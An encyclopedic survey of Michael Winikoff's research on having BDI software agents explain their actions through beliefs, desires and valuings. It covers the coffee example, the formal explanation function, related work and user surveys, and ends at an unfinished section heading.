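# Michael Winikoff's work on explaining BDI agent behaviour through beliefs, desires and valuings

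## What the explanations are made of: beliefs, desires and valuings

Michael Winikoff is a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. He studies how to engineer autonomous software, which makes decisions and acts on them without waiting for a person's approval. He and several co-authors have developed a method that lets such a program answer "why did you do that?" in the terms people use for their own actions. The answer consists of what the program believed, which goal it was pursuing and which of the available courses of action it preferred.

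Winikoff's motive for explaining agent behaviour is trust. According to a profile from the University of Otago, where he was previously professor of information science, he believes that good decisions and a track record are not enough to earn people's confidence, and that understanding how software decides helps people to trust it. In *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2018) named three prerequisites for trust: explanation, recourse for people whom a system harms, and verification, meaning assurance (often mathematical) that the system behaves as it should. His goal was "appropriate" trust, in which people come to trust a system that deserves it and distrust one that does not.

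Winikoff cited older research in support. Teach and Shortliffe, who studied physicians' attitudes to medical decision-support software, found that physicians ranked the ability to explain advice as a system's most important attribute and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Stormont, writing on autonomous systems in disaster zones, suggested that unpredictability may undermine confidence more than unreliability does. Winikoff gave an example of how unpredictability might affect trust in *How to make robots that we can trust*, a 2017 article for general readers in The Conversation. Software that coordinates a relief operation may give a rescuer a task that looks odd to the rescuer but is right for the operation as a whole. Without an explanation, the rescuer is unlikely to trust the assignment. Winikoff acknowledged in the same article that nobody had yet run the experiments to establish what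 people need to trust such systems, and he called his prerequisites "educated guesses".

### BDI agents

The method applies to BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents. These programs choose their actions using explicit records of what they currently treat as true, the goals they are trying to achieve, and the plans they have committed to. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intention and practical reasoning.

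A programmer gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the goal or event it responds to), a condition that specifies when it can be used, and a body of steps. When the agent adopts a goal, it finds the plans with a matching trigger, chooses one whose condition it believes holds, and works through the steps. Each step is either an action or a sub-goal, and the agent handles each sub-goal by the same procedure.

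Much of the material for an explanation therefore already exists inside the program. This is unusual. Winikoff (2026) points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that most research on explainable AI concerns machine learning, and much less deals with agents that pursue goals. Another kind of program could make the decisions, with a separate model of goals and beliefs added to explain them. Winikoff considered that arrangement in his paper on trust and noted that the reasoning in the explanation may then differ from the reasoning that produced the action.

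### Three kinds of reason

Winikoff and his co-authors drew the content of the explanations from psychology, particularly Bertram Malle's work on how ordinary people explain behaviour. In *F.EX*, a manual for classifying such explanations, Malle (2000) first separates what people do intentionally from what happens to them. "Anne was yawning because she hadn't slept enough" gives a cause, since Anne did not choose to yawn. An intentional action calls for a reason, which is a mental state that the person had when deciding, was at least dimly aware of, and regarded as reasonable grounds for acting. To check whether an explanation gives a reason, Malle suggests adding "and that was her reason for choosing to do it" and seeing whether the result makes sense.

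Reasons come in three kinds:

- A desire is a state that events can fulfil, and it concerns something that is not yet the case. Anne watered the plants because she wanted them to thrive.
- A belief can be true or false. Anne refused a salesman's offer because she didn't have any money. Speakers often leave out "she believed" and mention only the fact, as here.
- A valuing is a liking, an attitude or an appreciation, or the negative counterpart of one. Anne applauded the musicians because she liked how they played. Nothing could fulfil her liking, and it is neither true nor false.

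The verb alone does not determine which kind is present, since "like" expresses a desire in "I would like to get to know her" and a valuing in "I liked how they played".

BDI agents already have counterparts to beliefs and desires. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add valuings, and argue that explanations built from these three concepts should be comprehensible because people know the concepts from explaining themselves to one another. They also cite experiments by de Graaf and Malle (2019) and Thellman and colleagues (2017) in which people used beliefs and desires to explain what robots did.

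This is an argument by analogy, and it leaves several questions open. People may describe a robot in these terms and still find the robot's own explanations in those terms unhelpful or too long. Beliefs, desires and valuings may also not be enough. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, mentions work by Kaptein and colleagues, who argue that some explanations also need emotions ("I called the hospital because I was scared"). A program that talks about its desires may also encourage people to think it is more human than it is, and Winikoff's 2018 paper listed the effects of this on trust among the questions for research. To test comprehensibility, Winikoff and his co-authors ran surveys in which people compared explanations with different components.

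### The coffee example

Nearly all of this work uses the same story. Jo, an academic, is visiting colleagues at another university and needs coffee. The kitchen near Ann's office has a free machine that requires a staff card and makes what Winikoff and colleagues call a "coffee-like substance". Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, also free, but Ann has to be there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

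The agent's knowledge of these possibilities takes the form of a goal tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into sub-goals and finally into actions. (The 2026 paper calls it a goal-plan tree.) In Winikoff, Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, the first paper to carry that title, the definition of a goal G fits on one line:

G ::= A | Seq(G₁, …, Gₙ) | And(G₁, …, Gₙ) | Or(O₁, …, Oₙ)

A goal is either a single action A, a series of sub-goals to complete in order (Seq), a set of sub-goals to complete in any order (And), or a choice (Or). Each option Oᵢ in a choice pairs a sub-goal with a condition Cᵢ, and the agent may select the option only if it believes the condition holds. Actions also have conditions. For instance, to get coffee in Ann's office, the agent must be in the office and have a pod, which it gets through the earlier action of taking one.

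The top goal in Jo's tree is to get coffee, which is a choice among three options. Each option is annotated with the coffee's quality, its cost and its distance from Jo.

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | C₁: a staff card is available | bad | none | from Jo to the kitchen |
| Ann's office | C₂: Ann is in her office | good | none | from Jo to the office |
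| Shop | C₃: Jo has money | very good | high | from Jo to the shop |

Each option breaks down into a sequence of steps. For the shop option, the agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee. For the kitchen option, the agent gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. The first of these steps involves a smaller choice between using its own card and borrowing a colleague's.

Suppose that Ann is out, a card is available and Jo has money. Jo cannot get coffee from the office, but he can get it from the kitchen or the shop, and he goes to the shop. His desire for coffee and his beliefs about Ann and his money explain why the shop was possible and the office was not. They do not explain why he chose the shop over the kitchen. To explain that choice, we also need a valuing, namely that he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

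The concept of valuing changed slightly when it moved from psychology to software. Malle's valuings are mostly attitudes to one thing, such as enjoying skiing, whereas in Winikoff's method a valuing is the agent's preference for one option over the others in a particular situation.

### Values and valuings

Valuings are based on values but also depend on circumstances, hence the phrase "in this situation". Values are lasting, general drivers of choice, such as health or saving money. The 2018 paper takes its idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that people share a set of basic values but prioritize them differently.

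Jo might value good coffee, saving money and saving time throughout the month. Soon after payday, he buys coffee from the shop. At the end of the month, when his salary has nearly run out, he takes the free, bad coffee from the kitchen. His valuing of the two options has reversed, although his values haven't changed. (If he couldn't afford a cup at all, the condition for buying from the shop would fail, and a belief would be enough to explain his choice.) His values alone would fit either decision, so an explanation of what he did today has to include the valuing.

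Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had proposed a way for an agent to arrive at such shifting preferences the year before, in *No Pizza for You*. Their example is a much simplified care robot that chooses a meal for an elderly person. It can serve toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from either a local company or a cheaper multinational, which they label "evil". Numbers attached to the plans give their effects on four values: desire (what the user feels like eating), health, wealth and sustainability. For example, fetching the multinational's pizza lowers wealth by 10 and sustainability by 5.

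How much a value v counts at a given moment is its current importance, CI(v):

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

Here sal(v, g) is the salience of the value v, meaning how relevant it is to the goal g. T(v) is the value's fixed target level, and S(v) is its present level, which decays over time unless it is promoted. The function f turns the shortfall into a weight. Cranefield and colleagues used f(x) = (max{x, 0})², so a value at or above its target has no importance, and a large shortfall counts disproportionately more than a small one.

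For example, suppose wealth has a salience of 1, a target of 100 and a present level of 80. Toast lowers wealth by 1, leaving a shortfall of 21 and giving wealth an importance of 441. Local pizza lowers it by 20, leaving a shortfall of 40 and an importance of 1,600. If wealth had started at 130, both meals would have left it above the target, so its importance would have been zero however high the salience. On this model, Jo can change his mind at the end of the month without changing his targets, because his wealth has fallen and saving money matters more to him.

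The agent has to consider all the values together, and early choices restrict later ones. For example, choosing pizza determines what there is to fetch and eat. An external constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination of choices under a set of rules, therefore searches the whole tree for the course of action with the lowest total importance across the values. The agent then follows that course. The meal example had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took about a quarter of a second.

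Cranefield and colleagues expected values to make explanation easier, because a few stable values can account for many unrelated decisions and so help a user understand the system and predict what it will do next. They left producing such explanations to future work, which the 2018 paper took up. It replaced the numerical effects with the descriptive labels in the table for the coffee example and assumed that the agent already has consistent preferences among its options. The explanation method therefore reports a preference without working it out or judging whether it is sensible. If an agent's priorities were badly chosen, its explanations would still report them accurately, which would help someone decide how far to rely on the agent.

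### The papers

Winikoff's own list of publications gives the following sequence:

- 2017: *No Pizza for You*, by Stephen Cranefield, Winikoff, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It covers the choice of plans by values.
- 2018: *Why Bad Coffee? Explaining Agent Plans with Valuings*, by Winikoff, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, at the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. It introduces the explanation method and reports a first survey.
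- 2021: *Why Bad Coffee? Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour with Valuings*, by Winikoff, Galina Sidorenko, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. This is the full version of the method, and a short summary followed in 2022.
- 2023: *Evaluating a mechanism for explaining BDI agent behaviour*, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, at EXTRAAMAS, a workshop on explainable and transparent agents. It reports the second survey.
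- 2026: *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, by Winikoff alone, at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. It extends the method to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?" and reports a third study with human participants.

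## How the agent works out why it acted

The 2018 and 2021 papers define the explanation method as a mathematical function, E. It takes four inputs: a question of the form "why did you do N?", the agent's goal tree, the trace (an ordered record of what the agent did) and the agent's beliefs at each choice. It returns a set of explanatory factors, each a single reason such as one belief or one desire, and a later step puts the set into English. If N is not in the trace, the agent never did it and the question makes no sense, so the function returns the symbol ⊥.

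Every factor comes from the tree or the stored record of the run, so two people who ask the same question about the same run get the same reasons.

### Collecting reasons from the tree

The calculation starts at the top goal and works downwards. What it collects depends on the type of node it has reached:

- At an action, it collects the action's precondition, because the agent could not have acted unless the precondition held.
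- At a Seq or And goal, it collects whatever the sub-goals contribute and adds nothing.
- At an Or goal, it collects what the sub-goals contribute and adds the reasons for the choice.

The function skips branches that could not have made a difference. A sub-goal Gᵢ is relevant only if something under it happened before the agent did N, or formally, if n(Gᵢ) ∩ T≺N ≠ ∅, where n(Gᵢ) is the set of all node names in the part of the tree under Gᵢ, and T≺N is the part of the trace before N. Suppose Jo took his own staff card, walked to the kitchen and got coffee there. To explain the walk, the function examines the staff-card sub-goal, which Jo had already completed. It ignores getting the coffee, which came later, and the steps for the office and the shop, which he never began.

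This test is broad. The explanation of Jo's walk will include his reasons for using his own card instead of a colleague's, which have little to do with walking. Winikoff's 2026 paper gives a narrower definition, under which a preference counts only if the choice lies on the path from the top goal down to the action being explained. It also drops any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, it leaves out that Jo must be at the shop to get coffee there, because going to the shop ensures that he is.

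### The reasons for a choice

Winikoff and colleagues regard the choice between options as the heart of the problem, and it has the most complicated definition. If the agent selected option Oᵢ, the reasons for the choice are:

pref(Oᵢ) = {Cᵢ} ∪ {¬Cⱼ : j ≠ i, Cⱼ false} ∪ {{Vⱼ : j ≠ i, Cⱼ true} ≺ Vᵢ}

Here Cᵢ is the option's condition, Vᵢ is its set of labels for quality, cost and distance, and ≺ means "is less preferred than". The formula means that the condition of the chosen option held, the conditions of some other options failed, and the agent preferred its choice to the options still available. "True" and "false" refer to the agent's beliefs when it made the choice, so an agent that was wrong about where Ann was will give its mistaken belief as a reason, which correctly explains why it acted.

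The explanation mentions each rejected option once, either as unavailable or as less attractive. If every other option was unavailable, the explanation omits the valuing because the agent had only one option.

Two kinds of choice need fewer reasons, and neither involves a valuing. In many BDI systems, the agent considers its plans in a fixed order and takes the first usable one. Winikoff then includes only the failed conditions of plans earlier in the order, because the agent never considered the later ones. When the options exclude one another, one condition holding implies that the others failed, so he leaves the others out.

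### Links, desires and failed attempts

The function so far yields only beliefs and valuings. The papers add other kinds of factor to it in turn.

A link is a reason of the form "I did this so that I could do that later". In the 2018 paper, an action A has a link to a later action A′ if A′ would be impossible without the result of A. Requiring the result of A to guarantee the precondition of A′ would be too strict. Taking a pod gives Jo a pod, for example, but to make coffee in Ann's office he also has to be in the office. Formally, there is a link A ↦ A′ when A′ comes after A, post(A) is not empty and post(A) ⊆ pre(A′), where post(A) is the set of facts that A makes true and pre(A′) is the set that A′ needs. Winikoff and colleagues extend links to chains of actions and to goals, whose preconditions and results they work out from those of the sub-goals.

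Desires are the goals above N in the tree, except Or goals, which are only choices. If Jo took his own card, he did so to get kitchen coffee. The goal directly above that action, getting a staff card, is an Or goal and less specific than what he did, so mentioning it would add nothing. The same rule excludes the top goal of getting coffee, which anyone can infer from the goal of getting kitchen coffee.

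Failed attempts matter to the explanation because agents often recover by trying something else. When an action fails, the Seq or And goal above it fails too. The failure moves up the tree until it reaches a choice, where the agent takes another option if one remains. The explanation then includes the factor "I tried this and it failed" instead of listing that option as unavailable or less preferred.

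For example, Jo sets out to get pod coffee from Ann's office while she is in, but she leaves for a meeting before he arrives, so he goes to the shop instead. If asked why he got shop coffee, he can answer that he had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried to get pod coffee but failed. Without the last factor, the answer would leave out that the office was his first choice. The distance labels in the valuing have also changed, because the method measures distance from where Jo now stands. He still prefers the shop, even though it is far away and the kitchen is close.

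### A worked example

Suppose now that Ann is out from the start, a staff card is available, and Jo has money and is already near the shop. The question is "why did you go to the shop?" The function returns five factors:

| Factor | Kind | In English |
|---|---|---|
| haveMoney | belief | I had money. |
| ¬AnnInOffice | belief | Ann was not in her office. |
| {⟨bad, none, high⟩} ≺ ⟨veryGood, high, none⟩ | valuing | I preferred very good, expensive coffee nearby to bad, free coffee far away. |
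| goto(shop) ↦ getCoffee(shop) | link | I needed to go to the shop in order to get coffee there. |
| Desire: getShopCoffee | desire | I wanted to get coffee from the shop. |

The answer does not include the staff card as a factor. The card matters only because it makes the kitchen available, which is why the answer compares the shop with the kitchen. Without a card, the answer would contain the belief "no staff card was available" instead of the valuing.

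Actions further down the tree involve more than one choice and so have more reasons. In Winikoff's 2026 example, Jo has picked up his own card on the way to the kitchen, a colleague's card was also available, he has money, and Ann is out. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors: he wanted kitchen coffee, he had his own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, he preferred using his own card to borrowing one, and he preferred the kitchen's coffee to the shop's. The answer is this long even though the 2026 definition omits links and failed attempts.

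### Turning a preference into a reason

As it stands, the valuing is the least informative of the five factors, because the method assumes that an agent takes the option it prefers among those available. Anyone who knows that the kitchen was available and that Jo went to the shop can already work out that he preferred the shop, so they learn almost nothing from "I preferred the shop".

The 2018 paper suggested using the priorities among quality, cost and distance to give a more precise reason, and the 2021 paper supplied an algorithm that does this when it translates the factors into English. Winikoff and colleagues illustrate it with the question "why did you pay at the shop?", again with Jo starting close by. If coffee quality is the most important attribute, the algorithm turns the preference into a statement that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If the agent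 went against its most important attribute, the explanation includes that fact, saying that it chose the kitchen's poorer coffee, despite caring most about quality, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

A listener who learns from these sentences that Jo puts quality first can predict that Jo will walk past the free machine again tomorrow, but would stop doing so if the kitchen got a better one. A listener who thinks cost should come first can object to that ranking.

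The algorithm's explanation can still make the choice look better than it was. When quality and price are equally important to the agent and distance matters less, the explanation in the example is that the shop is better than the office and the kitchen on quality and distance. It omits price, on which the shop is the worst of the three. Each part of the explanation is true, but a listener would not learn from it that Jo had made a trade-off.

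### Running time

An explanation is of little use if it takes too long to produce. Finding the desires only requires walking up the tree from N. Links depend on the tree, not on what the agent did, so a program can work them out in advance, although it may have to check every pair of nodes. The main function takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, because at each node it may have to compare everything below it with the trace.

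Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to producing these explanations. The 2018 paper reports tests of an unoptimised prototype on artificial trees that alternated choices with sequences. With three options at each choice and three steps in each option, one level of choices gives 13 nodes, two levels give 121 and three give 1,093. For trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes, the prototype produced an explanation in under 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The paper also mentions a real BDI system for managing business processes, whose goal tree had 57 nodes. The 2021 paper presents a replacement procedure whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

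### Harbers's templates

Maaike Harbers had already produced explanations from goal trees in her 2011 thesis on agents for virtual training. Winikoff describes her method as a set of fixed patterns for extracting reasons from the tree, whereas his own is a general algorithm. For comparison, he and his co-authors used the pattern that gives the agent's goal and the beliefs that made the action possible, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room."

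For Jo's trip to the shop, this pattern gives "I wanted coffee; I had money", which leaves out the valuing that would explain why he didn't choose the kitchen. According to the 2018 paper, the newer method gives every reason that Harbers's templates would give and adds others, so its answers are longer.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. Winikoff's method meets this standard only if the goal tree is the one the agent actually ran, not a separate model added to explain another kind of program.

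Even for a true BDI agent, someone has to write the tree. The programmer writes the plans anyway, but the method also needs the preconditions and results of actions, the labels on the options and the agent's preferences among them. A careless description of any of these will produce a fluent but wrong explanation.

The plans themselves may also be hard to understand. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) point out that BDI programs have proved harder to explain than their everyday vocabulary suggests. Low-level plans are often very detailed and full of programming devices, so following them can take as much effort as debugging any other program. Dennis and Oren instead propose a dialogue in which the agent and the person reveal their accounts of what happened, step by step, until they find where they differ. They might differ over a plan, its priority,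 an initial belief or something the agent perceived. The person does not have to hear reasons they already know, but they do need an account of their own to compare.

### Explaining from the record of a run

One weakness of the 2021 method is that its goal tree doesn't record when actions happen. If a robot picks up rubbish twenty times, the tree contains a single node for that action, though the reasons may differ each time. *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 workshop paper by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, addresses this by using a time-stamped record of the plans the agent carried out and its beliefs at each moment. Every factor in the explanation carries a time. The system explains agents written in AgentSpeak, a standard language for BDI programs, and specifically in Jason, a widely used version of it.

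They demonstrated it on a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. To explain why the robot picked up rubbish at time 2, the program returned factors including the belief that there was rubbish at that time and the belief at time 1 that there was none, which had kept the robot searching. It also returned five desires, with names such as "ensure_pick_rec" and "checkslot_base". These are faithful to the program, but only someone who knows the code would understand them, which supports Dennis and Oren's complaint.

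The output contained no valuings because Jason takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. There is therefore no preference to report unless somebody has recorded one separately. Standard AgentSpeak programs often don't state preconditions or results either. Winikoff and colleagues omit factors for which this information is missing, and argue that the explanation may be less detailed but will not be wrong. They had software for recording a run automatically, but for the demonstration they translated the record by hand into the form the explaining program needs.

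AgentSpeaX also lets one agent ask another "why?" and receive the factors as data, which it can reason about or pass on to a person. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari likewise explain the behaviour of AgentSpeak agents by combining a record of the run with the triggers and conditions of their plans.

### Systems with several components

An accurate record of an agent's beliefs does not show where a false belief came from. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform any other manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second reason and eventually finds that the car had prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image-processing software had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying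 packages, as a person. An explanation that covered only the car's goals and preferences would not have revealed this fault.

Winikoff's proposal gives each component its own "black box" recorder and its own explaining program, suited to how that component works. The method for BDI agents would explain components that run on BDI plans, while image recognition would need another technique. The person uses a single interface, which passes questions to the right explainer and leaves out what the person already knows. Answers contain references to other components, so a follow-up question about a belief can go to the component that supplied it.

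This is a design with much still unresolved. Several components may share responsibility for one decision. For example, the sensing software might rule out braking, a set of rules might then reject a lane change, and a planner might select the least bad collision. A complete record could also need a lot of storage. Winikoff asks how anyone could verify that an explanation is authentic and honest, and suggests separate recording hardware or encryption to prevent tampering. Even with a secure record, a badly written goal tree would produce a bad explanation.

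### Agents that learn

Machine-learned agents are harder to explain because they generally have no goal tree. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) have no explicit beliefs, so an observer can infer their intentions only as probabilities. The 2018 coffee paper ends with the question of whether researchers could derive a BDI model from learned behaviour or maintain one alongside it.

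Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, offer a similar kind of explanation using only observations of what the agent does, without access to its program. A person first chooses a vocabulary for describing situations, such as whether a car is moving fast or has an object ahead. The method then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation and which situation follows, and turns these counts into a graph of probabilities. The person proposes desires that the agent might have, and the method calculates how strongly the agent appears to intend each one at a given moment. The method uses these numbers to explain what the agent wants, how it plans to get it and why it would take a particular action.

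In Winikoff's method, desires are entries in the agent's own program. Here they are hypotheses, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure how well they fit. If the agent shows no apparent intention in some situations, the person can propose further desires or describe the situations differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also acknowledge that a simpler graph is easier to understand but may describe the agent less reliably.

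*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the technique to driving. In one situation, the car was moving fast with an object ahead, and the method gave an intention value of 0.993 for keeping to the lane. Braking, accelerating or going straight would each have served that intention, so the intention cannot explain why the car did one of these and not another. In a second situation, the car was moving slowly on a lane divider, and the value for changing to the right-hand lane was 0.589. The plan for that change included slowing down, which looked like a poor way to carry it out. The paper suggests that slowing down probably served another desire that was not on the list.

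## Which explanations people preferred

In surveys published in 2018 and 2023, Winikoff and his co-authors showed people several answers to the same "why?" question and asked which they preferred. Each answer contained a different mixture, so the results give some idea of which kinds of reasons people prefer.

### The coffee survey

The 2018 survey used the story of Jo's coffee. Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them 50 US cents for about five minutes' work. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the story, in which Jo got his coffee from Ann's office (42 people), the shop (37) or the kitchen (30).

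Each group saw five explanations, which the researchers had written by hand. In the group where Jo used Ann's machine, they were:

- beliefs only (Jo had no money, and Ann was in her room)
- a goal and a belief, following Harbers's pattern
- a specific valuing: "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"
- a vague valuing: "This is the best possible coffee available"
- a valuing and a belief, which consisted of the vague sentence followed by "I had no money"

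Participants scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for believability, acceptability and comprehensibility, then ranked all five. Overall, the specific valuing and the combination of valuing and belief did best. The vague valuing came last in the office and kitchen groups but did better in the shop group. Winikoff and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 summary that it was a good explanation there because the shop does have the best coffee.

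The statistical support for this ordering is patchy. Five explanations make ten pairs in each group, and only 11 of the 30 differences in ranking were significant after correction for multiple tests:

- **Ann's office:** The vague valuing ranked below the specific valuing and below the combination. No other difference was significant, so this group provides no firm evidence that people prefer valuings to beliefs or to Harbers's pattern.
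- **Shop:** Beliefs alone did worse than everything else. Harbers's pattern contains no valuing, but it did not differ significantly from the explanations that had one.
- **Kitchen:** The combination beat beliefs alone, Harbers's pattern and the vague valuing. The specific valuing beat Harbers's pattern and the vague valuing, but not beliefs alone.

In the shop and kitchen groups, the combination had a better average rank than the specific valuing, and Winikoff and colleagues took this to mean that valuings alone were not sufficient. However, the difference was not significant in any group. In their 2022 summary, they also reported that the combination and the specific valuing were better than the other explanations, with "all p values < 0.05". In the 2018 paper, that threshold applies to a test of whether the five explanations differed at all within each group, which is a much weaker finding.

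The wording also complicates the case for valuings. In the office group, people ranked the combination significantly higher than the vague valuing, though the only difference was the added words "I had no money". So they liked the added belief, which told them why Jo had not gone to the shop and therefore why Ann's coffee was the best he could get.

In each group, between 54% and 69% of people wanted no further explanation. Most of the others wanted to have a dialogue with the system or see its source code. These figures are for whole groups, so they do not show which of the five explanations satisfied people.

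### The bus-ticket survey

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different story and included links, which the coffee survey had left out. In the story, SAM, a smartphone assistant, knows that its user gets home by walking, by cycling if a bicycle is available, or by bus if there is money on the user's card. One afternoon, SAM buys a bus ticket without being asked. The user, who usually walks or cycles, is surprised and presses a "please explain" button.

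The researchers advertised the survey in lectures at the Otago Business School, by email to students at Frank and Virginia Dignum's institutions, and on social media. They received 74 complete responses. More than a third of the respondents had a doctorate, so they were not typical smartphone users.

The explanations drew on four kinds of factor. The beliefs were that money was available but a bicycle was not. The valuing was that the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM added, "I believe that is the most important factor for you". The link was that SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus. The desire was SAM's goal of allowing the user to catch the bus.

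Respondents saw five explanations in random order, each with a different mix of these factors. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each explanation was believable ("I can imagine a human giving this answer"), acceptable (a valid explanation of what the software did) and comprehensible. Then they ranked all five. The table gives the average ratings, with the most preferred explanation at the top. In the last column, a higher number means a better ranking.

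| Explanation | Words | Believable | Acceptable | Comprehensible | Ranking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | 36 | 4.80 | 5.14 | 5.77 | 0.475 |
| All four kinds | 63 | 3.90 | 5.12 | 5.55 | 0 (baseline) |
| Valuing only | 27 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 5.62 | −0.154 |
| Beliefs and desire | 20 | 3.76 | 4.45 | 4.85 | −0.887 |
| Beliefs only | 9 | 3.73 | 3.76 | 4.99 | −1.077 |

The explanation with all four kinds of factor was among the most acceptable, but it was no more believable than beliefs alone. People seem to have considered it valid but not something anyone would actually say. The valuing alone had the highest average rating for believability and a middling one for acceptability. Beliefs plus valuing did well on all three ratings, and no other explanation was significantly better on any of them.

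All three explanations with a valuing were significantly more comprehensible than the two without. This may be because those two omit the deciding reason, as they would for Jo's choice of the shop over the kitchen. The user in the story could still have walked. The survey therefore supports including valuings when a choice depended on them, as Winikoff's method does.

### How much each kind of reason added

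To analyse the rankings, Winikoff and Sidorenko used a rank-ordered logit model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks a favourite from all five explanations, then a favourite from the remaining four, and so on. Each explanation j has a coefficient βⱼ, and the probability that a person picks it next is

P(j) = exp(βⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βₖ)

where the sum runs over the explanations the person has not yet ranked. Only differences between coefficients matter, so the researchers set the explanation with all four kinds of factor to zero and measured the others against it.

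With the coefficients in the table, the model predicts that about 38% of people would rank beliefs plus valuing first, 24% the explanation with all four kinds, 20% the valuing alone, and 18% one of the two explanations without a valuing. Beliefs plus valuing ranked significantly above every other explanation. The explanation with all four kinds and the valuing alone were statistically tied for second, and the two explanations without a valuing were tied for last.

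The researchers then refitted the model with a coefficient for each kind of factor. They reported that including a valuing multiplied the odds of a person preferring an explanation by about 11, an increase of 1,002%. Beliefs raised the odds by 127% and desires by 72%, while links lowered them by 69%.

These figures do not agree with the coefficients for whole explanations, although they should. Both versions of the model use four free numbers to describe how the same five explanations compare, and either set of numbers can be converted exactly into the other. For example, beliefs plus valuing differs from beliefs alone only by the valuing. The coefficient for a valuing should therefore be 0.475 − (−1.077) = 1.552, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. The published coefficient is 2.402. The same conversion gives different results for the other factors too:

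| Factor | Odds multiplied by, as published | Odds multiplied by, from the whole-explanation coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | 11 | 4.7 |
| Beliefs | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Desire | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Link | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The two calculations must have differed somehow, but Winikoff and Sidorenko do not mention the mismatch. Valuings have the largest effect in both. With the smaller figure, about 83% of people would rank beliefs plus valuing above beliefs alone, and with the larger one, about 92%.

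The mismatch matters more for desires. In the analysis by factor, their effect has a p-value of 0.015, above the 0.005 threshold that the researchers used because they were running many tests. In the analysis of whole explanations, the difference between beliefs plus desire and beliefs alone has a p-value of 0.25. A simpler, direct pairwise comparison of the rankings also found no significant difference between those two explanations. These results give little reason to think that including the desire helped. It may have been too obvious, since anyone who sees that SAM has bought a bus ticket can guess that it wants the user to catch the bus.

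### Links and length

Before the survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko predicted that people would prefer explanations with valuings, prefer desires to beliefs, dislike links and prefer shorter explanations. The results supported the prediction about valuings but not the one about desires, as the analysis found no significant difference between the effects of desires and beliefs.

Winikoff and Sidorenko counted the prediction about links as confirmed, but the survey could not really test it. Only one explanation contained a link, and it was also the longest, at 63 words. People may have marked it down for the link, for its length or for repetition, since the link and the desire both amount to saying that SAM wanted the user to be able to take the bus. The researchers acknowledged the length problem and advised against dropping links until further testing. A fairer test would add a link to a short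 explanation and compare it with another of the same length without one.

The results did not support the prediction that people would prefer shorter explanations. The two shortest, at 9 and 20 words, ranked lowest, and the favourite had 36. Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded that designers should not limit explanations to a single belief or goal, as some earlier researchers had done. This is sensible advice, but the survey did not vary length independently of content. The two shortest explanations were also the only ones without a valuing, so their low rank may have nothing to do with their length. People seem willing to read a longer explanation if the extra words are informative. Among the three explanations with a valuing, adding 9 words of beliefs improved the ranking, but adding another 27 words for the link and the desire made it worse.

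### Earlier studies of goals and beliefs

The prediction that people would prefer explanations based on desires came from three earlier studies, which Winikoff and Sidorenko describe. None of the studies included valuings, and each explanation in them gave only one type of reason.

Broekens and colleagues (2010) asked 30 people to score explanations in a cooking task for how natural they sounded and how useful they would be for learning to make pancakes. Goals generally did better than beliefs, but a belief was more helpful when the action was one of several alternatives. Harbers and colleagues (2010) found much the same with 20 people and a firefighting scenario. Participants could choose the goal directly above the action, the goal above that, the beliefs or a link. They generally preferred goals, but they preferred beliefs when the agent had chosen among alternatives. They hardly ever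 chose links.

Kaptein and colleagues (2017) offered 19 adults and 19 children a single belief or a single goal to explain the actions of an assistant that helped a fictional child with diabetes. Both groups preferred goals, the adults more strongly. The researchers warned that the result might depend on context, since the children had diabetes and already knew the subject.

SAM chose to buy a bus ticket over the alternatives, so the poor performance of the explanation citing its desire fits the findings of Broekens and Harbers. If all the alternatives serve the same goal, that goal cannot explain why one was chosen, but a belief that rules out an alternative can help explain the choice. This would also explain why "I had no money" improved the vague explanation in the coffee survey.

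### When people want an explanation

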